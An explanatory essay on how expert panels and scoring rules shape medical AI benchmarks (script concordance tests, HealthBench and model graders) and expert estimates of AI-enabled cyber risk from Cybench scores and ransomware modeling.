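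These scores are out of date because they describe models from 2024 and early 2025. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 750 questions on 61 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, as part of a larger suite. Its headline ranking combines the test with 18 other sets of results, so a model's rank is weak evidence of how well it does this kind of reasoning.

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence on newer models, though with different questions. Its 787 items are about 194 real emergency patients, and the evidence accumulates from one item to the next. Two emergency physicians answered independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The models' scores are weighted kappas, which penalize an answer of +2 a quarter as much when the reference answer is +1 as when it is −2.

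Extended reasoning didn't improve either model's score. GPT-5.2 scored 0.677 without it and 0.676 with it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.662 without it and 0.652 with it. The models were also still some way behind the physicians. After the last item of each case, the models' rankings of the possible diagnoses had a correlation of at most 0.63 with the physicians' consensus, while the two physicians' rankings had a correlation of 0.77 with each other.

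Extended reasoning didn't always make the models more emphatic either. Claude moved a hypothesis up or down 737 times with extended reasoning and 418 times without it, while GPT-5.2 did so 323 times with it and 354 times without. These counts don't distinguish a +1 from a +2, but they make it unlikely that all reasoning models share the same tendency.

### Better scores for cautious answers

Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage argued in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores* (2013) that nobody should use aggregate scoring, several years before anyone gave the test to a language model. They reanalyzed an earlier test's results and found that examinees could have raised their scores drastically by never choosing −2 or +2. An examinee who chose 0 for every item without reading any would have outscored most of those who used the scale as intended.

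This happens because the ends of the scale earn less credit on average. Test writers tend to drop items on which the panel agrees too strongly, and those are often the items where a finding settles the question. The middle points also have neighbors on both sides, so an answer of 0 can earn partial credit whether the panel leans slightly toward the hypothesis or slightly against it, while +2 can earn credit only if the panel leans strongly toward it. A candidate who prefers the ends of the scale will therefore score worse than an equally knowledgeable one who doesn't.

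Lineberry and colleagues also objected that aggregate scoring makes the key logically inconsistent. If five panelists choose −1 and five choose +1, both answers earn full marks although they contradict each other. The answer halfway between them, 0, earns nothing.

Their remaining objection concerns reliability. Most studies of the test had reported Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently examinees perform across items, but had generally not examined how much scores would change with another panel or if the same people took the test again.

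Fournier and colleagues, who supported the test, anticipated part of this problem in 2008. They warned that test-wise students would notice if most of the answers were −1 or +1, and told test writers to spread the answers evenly over the scale. On this view, the tricks exploit badly balanced tests, and better item selection should stop them from working. Fournier and colleagues also acknowledged that the best scoring method was still under debate.

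In *Impact of panelists’ experience on script concordance test scores of medical students*, Peyrony, Hutin and colleagues (2020) tried this remedy by balancing items with extreme answers against items with middling ones. Their 75 panelists still chose 0 in 668 cases and +1 in 664, but −2 in only 243 and +2 in only 147. Always answering 0 would have matched 30% of the panelists' answers, while always answering +2 would have matched 7%. Balancing may have reduced the advantage of cautious answers, but it clearly didn't remove it.

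It also does nothing about the split panel with two contradictory right answers. To fix that, one has to change the scoring.

### How much of the overconfidence comes from the scoring

McCoy and colleagues found the models' excess of extreme answers, such as +2, in the answers themselves, which would be the same under any key. But the scoring rule determines how many points those answers lose, and so how far a low score reflects poor reasoning.

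Examinees who favor extreme answers can lose many points. For example, a test might have five items in which the finding always supports the hypothesis. On four of them, 2 of the 10 panelists choose 0, 6 choose +1 and 2 choose +2. On the fifth, 1 chooses 0, 3 choose +1 and 6 choose +2. An examinee who always answers +1 scores 90%, and one who always answers +2 scores 47%, although both get the direction right every time. This example penalizes extreme answers less than the French panel did, because its panel chooses +1 about twice as often as +2, while the French panel chose +1 between four and five times as often.

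No real model is that crude. But a model that gave the most popular answer on four of these items and exaggerated on one of the moderate ones would score 87% instead of 100%, a drop about as large as the gap between o3 and DeepSeek R1. A moderate tendency to exaggerate could explain much of the difference between models, and perhaps much of the gap between them and the attending physicians.

Whether an exaggerated answer is a mistake depends partly on the wording of the scale. Suppose urethral bleeding raises the chance of a ruptured urethra from 40% to 87%. On the urologists' scale, +2 means that it can only be this hypothesis, so the answer is +1. Fournier and colleagues suggest labelling +1 "likely" and +2 "very likely", which would make +2 a reasonable answer. Anyone assembling a benchmark from ten sources needs to check that the scales mean the same thing.

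A language model may judge findings much as doctors do but have a lower threshold for calling the effect strong. This is the problem of strict and lenient raters that V-Dem's model tries to solve. İyigün, Dünki and colleagues, in *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, found that models ranked a panel's items in a broadly similar order to the experts but rated them too favorably overall. The size of this bias depended partly on how the researchers elicited the ratings.

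Several reanalyses could separate habit from judgment, and most need only the existing answers:

- **Merge the scale into three points** (less likely, no change, more likely) and rescore everyone. If the models catch up with the doctors, their problem was the strength of their answers. If they don't, they misjudge the direction or fail to spot irrelevant findings.
- **Soften every extreme answer**, turning −2 into −1 and +2 into +1, for models and doctors alike. If the models gain far more than the doctors, much of the original gap came from the interaction between their style and the scoring.
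- **Score an examinee who always answers 0.** A benchmark on which this baseline does well can't support strong claims about anyone's reasoning.
- **Ask for probabilities** before and after the finding, which requires new runs. The change in a model's stated probability doesn't depend on how it reads "+2".

The models could still do worse on the first of these tests, because McCoy and colleagues also found that they failed to recognize uninformative findings, and that error remains even on a three-point scale. I can't usefully guess the result without the item-level answers, but the two errors need different remedies. A clearer scale might fix the other error, whereas failing to recognize uninformative findings looks more like a real weakness in reasoning.

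None of these checks shows whether a model is overconfident in the ordinary sense of being wrong more often than its stated confidence implies. When a model gives stronger answers than the panel, the model might be right and the doctors might be too timid. For some findings, researchers have measured how much more common they are in patients who have the disease than in patients who don't. Items built on such findings would test the panel as well as the model, as Cooke's calibration questions do.

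### Junior and senior panels

Peyrony and colleagues also measured how scores change with the panel. In 2019, 985 French medical students took their 30-item test on cardiology and emergency medicine. The researchers scored the answers of the 935 students who had answered nearly all of it against different panels. The table gives the students' median score for each panel.

| Panel | 20 members | 15 members | 10 members |
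|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 69.1 | 70.1 | 68.4 |
| Less experienced physicians | 67.1 | 67.2 | 67.7 |
| More experienced physicians | 65.4 | 66.0 | 62.5 |

Students agreed most with the residents, who are closest to them in training, and least with the most experienced physicians. Peyrony and colleagues consider the differences small enough to allow junior doctors on panels. That seems fair for a practice exam, but physicians needed only about five years after residency to count as experienced, so a panel with much longer careers might differ more.

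Some individual scores changed more than the medians did. When the researchers replaced the residents with the experienced physicians, most students' scores changed by between a loss of 12 points and a gain of 4. Replacing emergency physicians with cardiologists shifted the average by only about one point, but individual scores could rise or fall by 8 to 10 points. Scores on a benchmark with 750 questions would be steadier than scores on a test with 30, but its builders should still avoid comparing a model's score under one panel with doctors' scores under another.

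The effect of panel size is harder to read from the table. The experienced panel's drop to 62.5 with ten members may be due to chance, because the researchers drew each panel only once. Fournier and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 members, with at least 15 for important exams, and cite evidence that going beyond 20 adds little. They care more about who the members are, and ask whether an exam that tests family doctors on gynecology should use a panel of gynecologists or of family doctors who practice it. The answer depends on what the exam is for, as it would when testing a chatbot that answers patients' questions.

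### One answer, partial credit or the whole distribution

The simplest alternative is a key with a single answer per item. Unless its builder allows ties, it can't give full marks to two contradictory answers, but it discards information about how the panel split. Mehandru and colleagues' two physicians chose exactly the same point only 52.6% of the time, so on nearly half of the judgments the adjudicated key must differ from at least one physician's answer. Weighted kappa reduces this problem by penalizing near misses less, but the penalty is the same whether or not the physicians had agreed.

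How strict the key is can change the impression a model makes. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* compared models with the 2025 St. Gallen panel, which votes on disputed questions in the treatment of early breast cancer. Agreement ranged from 54% to 64% when only the first choice counted, and from 77% to 89% when the top two did. (The second comparison left out questions with only two options, where it would have been meaningless.)

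The third possibility is to ask the model for a probability for each of the five points and compare these with the panel's shares. A suitable measure for an ordered scale is

D = Σ (Pₖ − Qₖ)², for k = 1 to 4

where Pₖ is the total probability that the model gives to the lowest k points and Qₖ is the share of panelists who chose them. D is zero when the two distributions match, and grows faster when the model's probability is far from the panel's answers. The table applies all three methods to the panel that split 6, 3 and 1. For the last row, the first two methods use the model's most probable answer.

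| Model's answer | Single answer | Aggregate credit | D (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of +1 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Certain of +2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Certain of 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| Certain of −2 | 0 | 0 | 2.90 |
| 10% on 0, 60% on +1, 30% on +2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only D distinguishes the model that is certain of +1 from the one that predicts how doctors divide. For the panel that split evenly between −1 and +1, a model certain of −1, 0 or +1 gets a D of 0.5, and a model has to put half its probability on −1 and half on +1 to reach zero. Avoiding the ends of the scale has no advantage, because a model does best by reporting its actual estimate of the shares.

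To score a model against the panel's distribution, the evaluator should ask it what share of physicians would choose each point on the scale. "How does this finding affect the hypothesis?" calls for a clinical judgment, and a model may give one answer with high confidence even if it would correctly predict that doctors are divided. Asking for shares measures how well the model predicts doctors' answers, which is useful for some purposes but is a different skill from treating patients.

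Small panels also limit what D can detect. If the whole profession divides 10%, 60% and 30%, a model that stated exactly those shares would still average a D of 0.03 against random panels of ten, because few panels would match the profession. With 20 members, the average would be 0.015. Such errors matter little when a model has the direction wrong, but they could easily reverse the order of two good models on a short test. If the builder publishes the panel's counts for every item, others can calculate the error and rescore the models by whichever of the three methods they prefer.

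## HealthBench and physicians' grading criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, grades chatbots' replies to patients. Unlike answers on the script concordance test, which allows only five options, these replies are free text, and two good ones may not have a sentence in common. HealthBench therefore has no ideal reply to compare against. Physicians wrote grading criteria for each of its 5,000 conversations, and a language model checks which criteria a reply meets.

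### Writing the criteria

According to Warner and colleagues, 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties took part. A language model wrote most of the conversations from the physicians' suggestions, and OpenAI filtered out any that were irrelevant, unrealistic or inconsistent. Each conversation ends with a user message that the model under test has to answer.

Every criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Positive points reward desirable content, such as advice to call an ambulance, and negative points penalize errors and dangerous advice. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

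The 34 *consensus criteria* are more general than the rest and cover important behavior such as referring emergencies. A consensus criterion applies to a conversation only if most of the physicians who considered it for that conversation found it appropriate. The 3,671 conversations with at least one consensus criterion form a subset called HealthBench Consensus.

Models' scores differ little on these better-supported criteria. In a chart of 2025 results from OpenAI, o3 leads GPT-4o by 28 points on the full benchmark (59.8 to 32.0) but by only 4 on the consensus subset (92.8 to 88.7). Most of the gap on the full benchmark must come from the case-specific criteria, which didn't go through that check.

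Some of the criteria contain mistakes. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan in *JHealthBench-L*, and more than a third of the problems they corrected in quality control came from the original benchmark. In one conversation, a breastfeeding mother on an antidepressant asks how to feel less groggy. A reply that suggested skipping a dose could earn 7 points under one criterion and lose 10 under another, because nobody had reconciled the different physicians' lists of criteria. In another conversation, a reply lost 8 points for explaining what to do when the ambulance arrives.

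### Scoring one reply

A reply's score is

score = points of all criteria met / sum of all positive points

Suppose a 58-year-old man writes that his chest has felt tight for half an hour and asks whether to take an antacid. The reply tells him to call an ambulance, lists sweating and arm pain as warning signs, and says he is having a heart attack. The criteria below are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Counted |
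|---|---|---|---|
| Advises calling an ambulance in the first two sentences | +10 | Yes | +10 |
| Tells him not to drive himself to hospital | +6 | No | 0 |
| Lists further warning signs | +5 | Yes | +5 |
| Asks about medicines and earlier heart trouble | +4 | No | 0 |
| Suggests trying an antacid first | −8 | No | 0 |
| States a diagnosis as certain | −5 | Yes | −5 |

The reply gets 10 of a possible 25 points, a score of 0.40. A grader who read "this is a heart attack" as a warning rather than a diagnosis would give it 0.60, so a single disputed judgment can change a score by 0.20.

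Under some criteria, the same omission counts twice. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a hemophilia patient keeps bleeding. One criterion gives 10 points for telling the user to call for help immediately, and another deducts 10 for failing to. The reply scored in the paper left this advice out and got −3 of 25 points, a score of −0.12. Including it would have brought the reply to 17 points, a score of 0.68.

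OpenAI averages a model's scores across all replies and raises the average to zero if it is negative. Ravichandran and colleagues describe a more lenient rule, which raises each negative score to zero before averaging. A model with scores of −0.5 and 0.7 gets 0.10 under OpenAI's rule and 0.35 under theirs. Ravichandran and colleagues work for the company that makes Dr. Info, a clinical assistant. They compare its score of 0.68 on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, with a published 0.46 for GPT-5. If they scored Dr. Info as they describe, part of that lead comes from the more lenient rule.

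HealthBench is still in use. Hisada and colleagues ran 18 models on their Japanese version in October and November 2026, and the best, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 0.627, so the conversations remain hard for current models. The benchmark's successor, HealthBench Professional (2026), has 525 cases from real clinicians' chats, according to *MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026).

### The model grader

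OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the grader. For each judgment, it receives the conversation, the reply and one criterion with its points, and returns a yes or no with an explanation. A criterion with several parts counts as met only if the reply meets all of them, though examples introduced by "such as" are optional. With a negative criterion, the grader must answer "yes" when the reply does the undesirable thing. This is easy to get backwards, so the instructions include worked examples.

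OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's judgments with physicians' using macro-F1. For the label "met", F1 is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts correct uses of the label, FP wrong uses and FN missed ones. Macro-F1 is the average of this figure and the same figure for "not met". The physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always said "met" would be right 77% of the time. Its F1 would be 0.87 for "met" and zero for "not met", for a macro-F1 of only 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme of the conversation.

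The physicians in this comparison judged only the 34 consensus criteria, so OpenAI's result is weak evidence of how well the grader handles the other 48,000 or so criteria, such as whether a reply gives the right drug dose.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed all 60,896 of the physicians' judgments to find out why physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, where a case is one reply judged on one criterion. They coded "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, then divided the variance of these labels, about 0.18, into three parts. The first comes from differences in how often each physician chose "met" overall, and the second from differences in how often replies met each criterion. The third comes from the particular case and how a particular physician judged it.

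| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The rate of "met" has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points across physicians and about 17 across criteria.

When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians who were unusually lenient or harsh, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. The drop was small because differences in overall leniency cause little of the disagreement. The squared difference between two physicians' labels is 1 if they disagree and 0 if they agree, so its average is the disagreement rate. Differences in overall leniency add twice the physician variance (2 × 0.0043), or about 0.9 percentage points, to that average. If every physician were equally lenient overall, they would still disagree on more than a fifth of cases,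 because they are lenient about different things.

Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8% as noise in physicians' judgment. This overstates the noise, because their statistical model has no term for the reply itself. The remainder therefore also includes factual differences between replies, such as whether they recommend an ambulance. The disagreement rate of 0.22 allows a rough correction. Half of it is 0.11, and subtracting the variance from leniency leaves about 0.106, or 59% of the total variance. The other 23% would come from differences between cases that physicians agree about. Disagreement over particular cases is still the largest part by far.

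Disagreement between physicians is also hard to predict. Borgohain and Mariathas found no pair of specialties with significantly different disagreement rates, and a model that used the full text of each case predicted disagreement no better than chance. No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement comes from individual physicians being inconsistent. Pathologists often give different answers when they read the same borderline biopsy twice, and physicians grading chatbot replies may do the same.

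### Missing context and medical ambiguity

Separate groups of physicians had already classified the uncertainty in users' messages for 8,526 cases. Some messages left out relevant facts or were ambiguously phrased, which a follow-up question could fix. Others raised questions that medicine can't yet answer.

| Uncertainty in the message | Cases | Disagreement | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
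|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

The odds are the chance of disagreement divided by the chance of agreement, so a 2.55-fold increase in the odds here means the disagreement rate only about doubles. Medical ambiguity had no measurable effect, although the interval in brackets is also consistent with a modest one.

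This surprising result has a plausible explanation. When the evidence on a treatment is mixed, physicians may all know this and can agree on whether the reply admitted it. But if a patient with chest pain doesn't give his age, one physician may picture a man of 25 and another a man of 70, so they will judge the same advice differently.

Missing context explains only about 3% of the variance in disagreement. But if physicians disagreed no more often about messages with missing context than about clear ones, the disagreement rate across all 8,526 cases would fall from 19% to 13%, removing nearly a third of the disagreements. This estimate assumes that missing context causes the extra disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas didn't adjust for which criterion the physicians were applying, and incomplete messages may come with criteria that are harder to judge. In the full dataset, 94% of the cases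 had exactly two graders, so nearly every disagreement is a tie.

Noticing missing facts is one of the skills HealthBench tests, so a benchmark builder can't simply fill them in. The criterion could instead specify what a good reply does without them, for example "asks the patient's age or gives advice that is safe at any age". In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead base each of their 17,688 criteria only on what a cancer patient's record contained when the decision was due, so graders don't have to guess what the model should have known.

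### Two physician groups in ClinConsensus

Zheng and colleagues built ClinConsensus, a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases. Each case has 30 yes-or-no criteria, which carry equal weight and no penalties. To test how reproducible the grading is, they had two separate groups of physicians judge replies from the same 11 models to the same 250 cases, which gave 82,500 matched decisions. One group had 90 physicians, mostly residents, and the other had 45, who were more senior.

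Macro-F1 between the groups averaged 0.772, higher than among HealthBench's physicians. More specific criteria may partly explain the higher agreement. *RubricsTree* (2026) reports that replacing broad scoring principles with narrow yes-or-no criteria raised a model grader's kappa with six experts from 0.43 to 0.79.

In ClinConsensus, agreement also varied with the model whose replies the physicians were grading, from 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 0.706 for Kimi K2.5. Zheng and colleagues found that physicians often disagreed about replies that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to go to the emergency room. Different physicians graded different models, so some of the variation may come from the graders.

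Physicians also wrote replies to 285 of the cases, and an independent group found that these met 34% of the criteria on average. GPT-5.2 met 52%, even though the model that graded it was stricter. This doesn't show that GPT-5.2 gives better advice, because a busy doctor doesn't write down 30 separate points and ClinConsensus doesn't penalize errors. In MedRealMM, a benchmark of Chinese online consultations that does penalize errors, the doctors' original replies scored higher than all 19 models. Two Claude models met more of the positive criteria than the doctors did, but they also received more penalties.

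### What it means for a grader to match physicians

Developers often accept a model grader if it agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. Suppose every label has a right answer, and two equally accurate physicians err independently. By the same arithmetic as in the example for Dawid and Skene's model, the 77.5% agreement in HealthBench then implies that each physician is right about 87% of the time. A grader that also agrees with each of them 77.5% of the time is right about 87% of the time too, so it is about as accurate as one physician. A perfect grader would agree with each of them about 87% of the time.

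A model can therefore agree with physicians more closely than they agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model on physicians' labels and tested it on replies from models it had not seen. It scored 0.844 against one physician group and 0.808 against the other, while the average between the two groups was 0.772. The model probably learned the physicians' common standard without their individual lapses, but it would also have learned any mistake that most of them make.

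A grader can also match the human agreement rate and still be biased. When many physicians share the grading, some are strict and some lenient, so their errors partly cancel. A single model grader applies its own leaning to every reply. In several recent benchmarks, that leaning was toward strictness:

- In ClinConsensus, GPT-5.1 marked 37% of criteria as met, while the two physician groups marked 51% and 54%.
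- Zhou and colleagues had three model graders and a physician panel score the same replies. The models gave average scores between 49 and 53, and the physicians gave 59.
- Hisada and colleagues tested nine grader set-ups, and all were stricter than the physicians' final labels, by 0.05 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Agreement statistics can hide the fact that model graders are all stricter than physicians. Zhou and colleagues' graders, for example, reached 0.81 to 0.83 on a chance-corrected measure of agreement with the physicians. Shared strictness may leave the ranking of models mostly intact, but it makes a comparison with human doctors unfair if physicians graded the doctors and a model graded the models.

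How graders compare with physicians also depends on what each is scored against. Hisada and colleagues' nine graders had F1 scores from 0.795 to 0.851 against adjudicated labels. The two sets of physicians' first judgments scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the same labels, higher than any grader, though this comparison favors the physicians because their judgments had helped to determine those labels. Scored against each other on the same kind of F1 measure, the physicians reached 0.756, which is lower than any grader's score but not directly comparable, since the graders were scored against the adjudicated labels. On 52 conversations that overlap with OpenAI's own data, graders working in English scored 0.667 to 0.674 against the physicians, who scored 0.728 against each other.

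Tests for accepting a grader can be too easy to pass. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compares its grader with the majority vote of three chief physicians on 159 items. The grader passes if its macro-F1 is at least the lower quartile of the reviewers' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their average. Checking fewer items widens the interval, which makes a mediocre grader more likely to pass the second test. *LiveMedBench* (2026) uses only 50 cases and two physicians for its check. It would be better to require the whole interval to lie above a minimum chosen in advance, and to report separately how often the grader is too strict and how often it is too lenient.

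### Guidelines or opinion

Even a perfect grader depends on its criteria, and some critics think physicians' opinions are a poor source for them. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, argue that HealthBench risks entrenching regional biases and individual physicians' habits. They want each criterion linked to a specific version of a clinical guideline, with a rating of the evidence behind it. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's weights come with no explanation of why one point matters more than another, and it generates its own criteria automatically from guidelines. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) keeps HealthBench's scoring formula but takes its answers from systematic reviews. Physicians have not yet validated its criteria.

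A citation would help a lot with factual criteria. Anyone could use it to check, for example, whether a patient may skip a dose of an antidepressant, and contradictory criteria would be easier to spot.

But guidelines differ between countries and change over time. Hisada and colleagues include a chest-pain case, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, in which a translated criterion required Brazil's emergency numbers. All 54 replies from the 18 models failed that criterion. When the physicians changed it to Japan's number, 119, 48 of the same replies passed. Across conversations that did not themselves need changes, rewording a criterion for Japan changed 17.7% of verdicts on identical replies, while regrading against an unchanged criterion changed 7.3%. The ranking of the models hardly moved, so a developer could not have found the problem from the ranking alone.

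Many criteria also have no guideline to support them. When Borgohain and Mariathas had language models sort the requirements in the consensus criteria, the models classified about 70% as normative, meaning that these requirements call for a value judgment rather than a check of a fact or procedure. No guideline specifies how much hedging is enough, or whether a response that omits "don't drive" should lose 6 points or 3.

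Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, consider expert opinions and guidelines weak substitutes for data on what happened to patients after treatment. They argue that if experts' views define the right answer, it becomes hard to recognize a model that knows more than the experts. This argument is strong for questions such as which of two drugs works better, where records of thousands of patients can show that a whole profession is wrong. It is weaker for judging a single reply, because one patient's outcome is an unreliable test.

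A benchmark can base its criteria on outcome data, guidelines and the panel's opinion if it labels each criterion by source, including the date of any guideline, and reports a separate score for each source. A developer could then see whether a model lost points for contradicting a clinical trial or for hedging less than the panel wanted.

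## Expert panels on AI-enabled cyber risk

Grading an AI model on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 computer-security puzzles, doesn't require an expert panel, because each puzzle hides a piece of text that the model either finds or doesn't. But the score doesn't measure how much more damage criminals could do with the model's help. Researchers led by SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management, have asked security experts to estimate this from the scores.

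### Five puzzles and a baseline

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, ran a pilot on one step of an imaginary attack. A criminal group has gained access to a large company and needs working malware. Without AI, the group has a 25% chance of success at this step, according to professional forecasters in another study. Experts looked at five Cybench puzzles and, for each one, estimated the group's chance of success if it had full use of a model that could solve that puzzle but none harder. The fastest human teams took from 7 minutes to five and a half hours to solve these puzzles, and Cybench uses that time as its measure of difficulty.

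The researchers invited 20 specialists from think tanks, universities, research labs and government. Eleven accepted, but two of them couldn't attend and two left halfway through the two-hour online workshop. The researchers also dropped two people who had misread the question. That left five experts with usable answers to every puzzle, plus answers to the first two puzzles from the two who left early.

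The organizers split the experts into two groups to keep the discussions small, and separated colleagues from the same organization. They used a hurried version of the IDEA protocol. Experts had seven and a half minutes to read each puzzle and give a first estimate, five minutes to discuss the puzzle within their group, and two and a half minutes to revise their estimate.

### Two groups, two answers

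The split was an accidental test of whether a second panel would reach the same answer. The table shows each group's average final estimate of the criminals' chance of success.

| Fastest human solution | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 14 |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 9 |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 25 |
| 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 34 |

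*Scalable Delphi*, which repeated the exercise with AI panelists, reports that the average gap is 16.6 percentage points. For the hardest puzzle, Group A thought AI would add 47 points to the baseline, while Group B thought 13.

Both groups argued sensibly. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B replied, in effect, that a puzzle is one isolated problem, while real malware work involves many connected ones, and that few people know how to use a model well. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more such puzzles won't settle the disagreement. They recommend measuring the risk more directly, for example with experiments that compare people working with and without AI.

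The two groups' estimates differed even when members within a group agreed. On each of the last three puzzles, Group B's two remaining members gave identical final estimates. Anyone who had convened only that group would have reported 38% for the hardest puzzle and no disagreement.

Some of the gap may come from who was in which group. Before discussing any puzzle, the two experts who stayed in Group B gave the lowest estimates of the five, though only by a couple of points. If five people with fixed opinions are divided at random into groups of three and two, the two most skeptical will make up the smaller group one time in ten. Discussion also contributed. On the last puzzle, one member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think more about whether the puzzle resembled a real network and less about whether it was hard. Another lowered their estimate on the first puzzle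 from 75% to 30% after the discussion, which could be herding or the correction of a misreading.

The 16.6-point gap is between a panel of three and a panel of two, so it is a poor guide to how far panels usually differ. It does show that readers can't take one small panel's figure as the profession's view, even when its members agree closely.

### What the order and the level support

Both groups ranked the puzzles in the same order, except that Group A put the 123-minute puzzle slightly below the 42-minute one. A user can therefore conclude with some confidence that a model that solves the hardest puzzles would help criminals more than one that solves only the easiest. This is enough to compare two models or to notice that the risk is growing.

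Even the order of the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experts saw the puzzles from easiest to hardest, with the solution times, and some said afterwards that they had felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. Presenting the puzzles in random order would have been a better test.

The level of the estimates matters when someone has to make a decision. Suppose a developer will add safeguards once the criminals' estimated chance of success passes 40%. Group A's estimates put a model that solves the 42-minute puzzle above that threshold, while Group B's put even a model that solves the hardest puzzle below it. Proposals for numerical risk limits, such as *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), therefore need a more reliable estimate of the level than this pilot can supply.

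V-Dem's model could adjust for a gap like this by treating it as a difference between strict and lenient raters. That isn't possible here, because 38% and 72% are probabilities, which mean the same thing whoever states them. If the groups answered the same question, at least one of them is badly wrong, but they may have answered different questions. Experts asked how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. The researchers noticed that people were answering under different assumptions.

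The paper's summary gives a range of 40–65% for a model that solves all of Cybench, but neither group's average for the hardest puzzle falls in that range. The average of all five experts' estimates is 58%, though no expert's final estimate was between 38% and 70%. A policymaker would learn more from the two groups' averages and the reason they differ. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) makes the related argument that analysts with little evidence have other tools for expressing uncertainty and needn't ask experts only for probabilities.

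### The puzzle that took too long

The 123-minute puzzle, called "Unbreakable", took the fastest team about three times as long as the previous puzzle. Yet Group A's estimate fell by two or three points, and Group B's rose by about as much. One expert called the puzzle more tedious than creative, and another suspected its solve time was misleading. Experts also pointed out that a puzzle can take hours because it depends on a small piece of specialized knowledge.

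A curve that plots risk against solution time would therefore show solving "Unbreakable" as a bigger advance than most of these experts thought it was. Murray and colleagues present such a curve, but only to illustrate the trend. The reversal in Group A is also mildly reassuring, because it shows that the group's members weren't just following the order of the puzzles.

### From one step to a whole attack

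The pilot covered one step. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine complete types of attack. For each type, they calculate

expected yearly damage = criminal groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is the product of the chances of succeeding at each stage, given success at the stage before. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one type, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, and language models supplied the estimates for the other eight.

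The researchers approached 43 experts for the ransomware panel, and nine agreed. They estimated ten quantities:

- the number of criminal groups and the number of attempts each makes per year
- the chance of success at six stages, from first gaining access to getting paid
- the size of the ransom and the victim's cost of recovery.

Each expert did this for five levels of AI ability, which makes 50 estimates per round. This panel also followed the IDEA protocol, so experts gave a range with each estimate and added written reasons. To reduce the experts' workload, the researchers didn't ask about stages at which criminals already succeed at least 85% of the time.

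The experts diverged most on counts and amounts of money, and these estimates spread further apart as the puzzles got harder. They diverged less on probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. When estimating the number of groups, some expected AI to bring in newcomers, while others thought that entering the business depends on money and reputation, which AI doesn't provide. The chance that the victim pays was one of the most disputed probabilities, because a model's performance on code puzzles is weak evidence of its skill at negotiation.

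Some answers suggest that the task was too hard for some experts. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same estimate at every level of AI ability. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ran from 0.08 to 0.80, so some experts whose estimates were far from the average were no less confident. That isn't necessarily a fault, since an outlier may know something the others don't.

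To combine the answers, the researchers fitted distributions to each expert's estimates. They then ran a simulation that repeatedly picked an expert at random, drew a value for every quantity from that expert's distributions, and multiplied the values. This pools the experts' overall estimates with equal weight. Drawing all the values from one expert at a time is sensible because someone who expects AI to help a lot at one stage probably expects the same at others.

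The resulting distribution was so skewed that more than three quarters of the simulated totals fell below the mean, which is the expected damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

### How uncertainty multiplies

The study's baseline for ransomware without AI has 10 groups, 200 attempts per group each year and a 60% chance of getting past the first stage. Multiplying these gives 1,200 attacks a year that would get past that stage. The table gives the 90% range for each quantity and two ranges for the product.

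| Quantity | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 500 | 6.7 |
| Chance of passing the first stage | 25% | 90% | 3.6 |
| Product, if all three err in the same direction | 19 | 18,000 | 960 |
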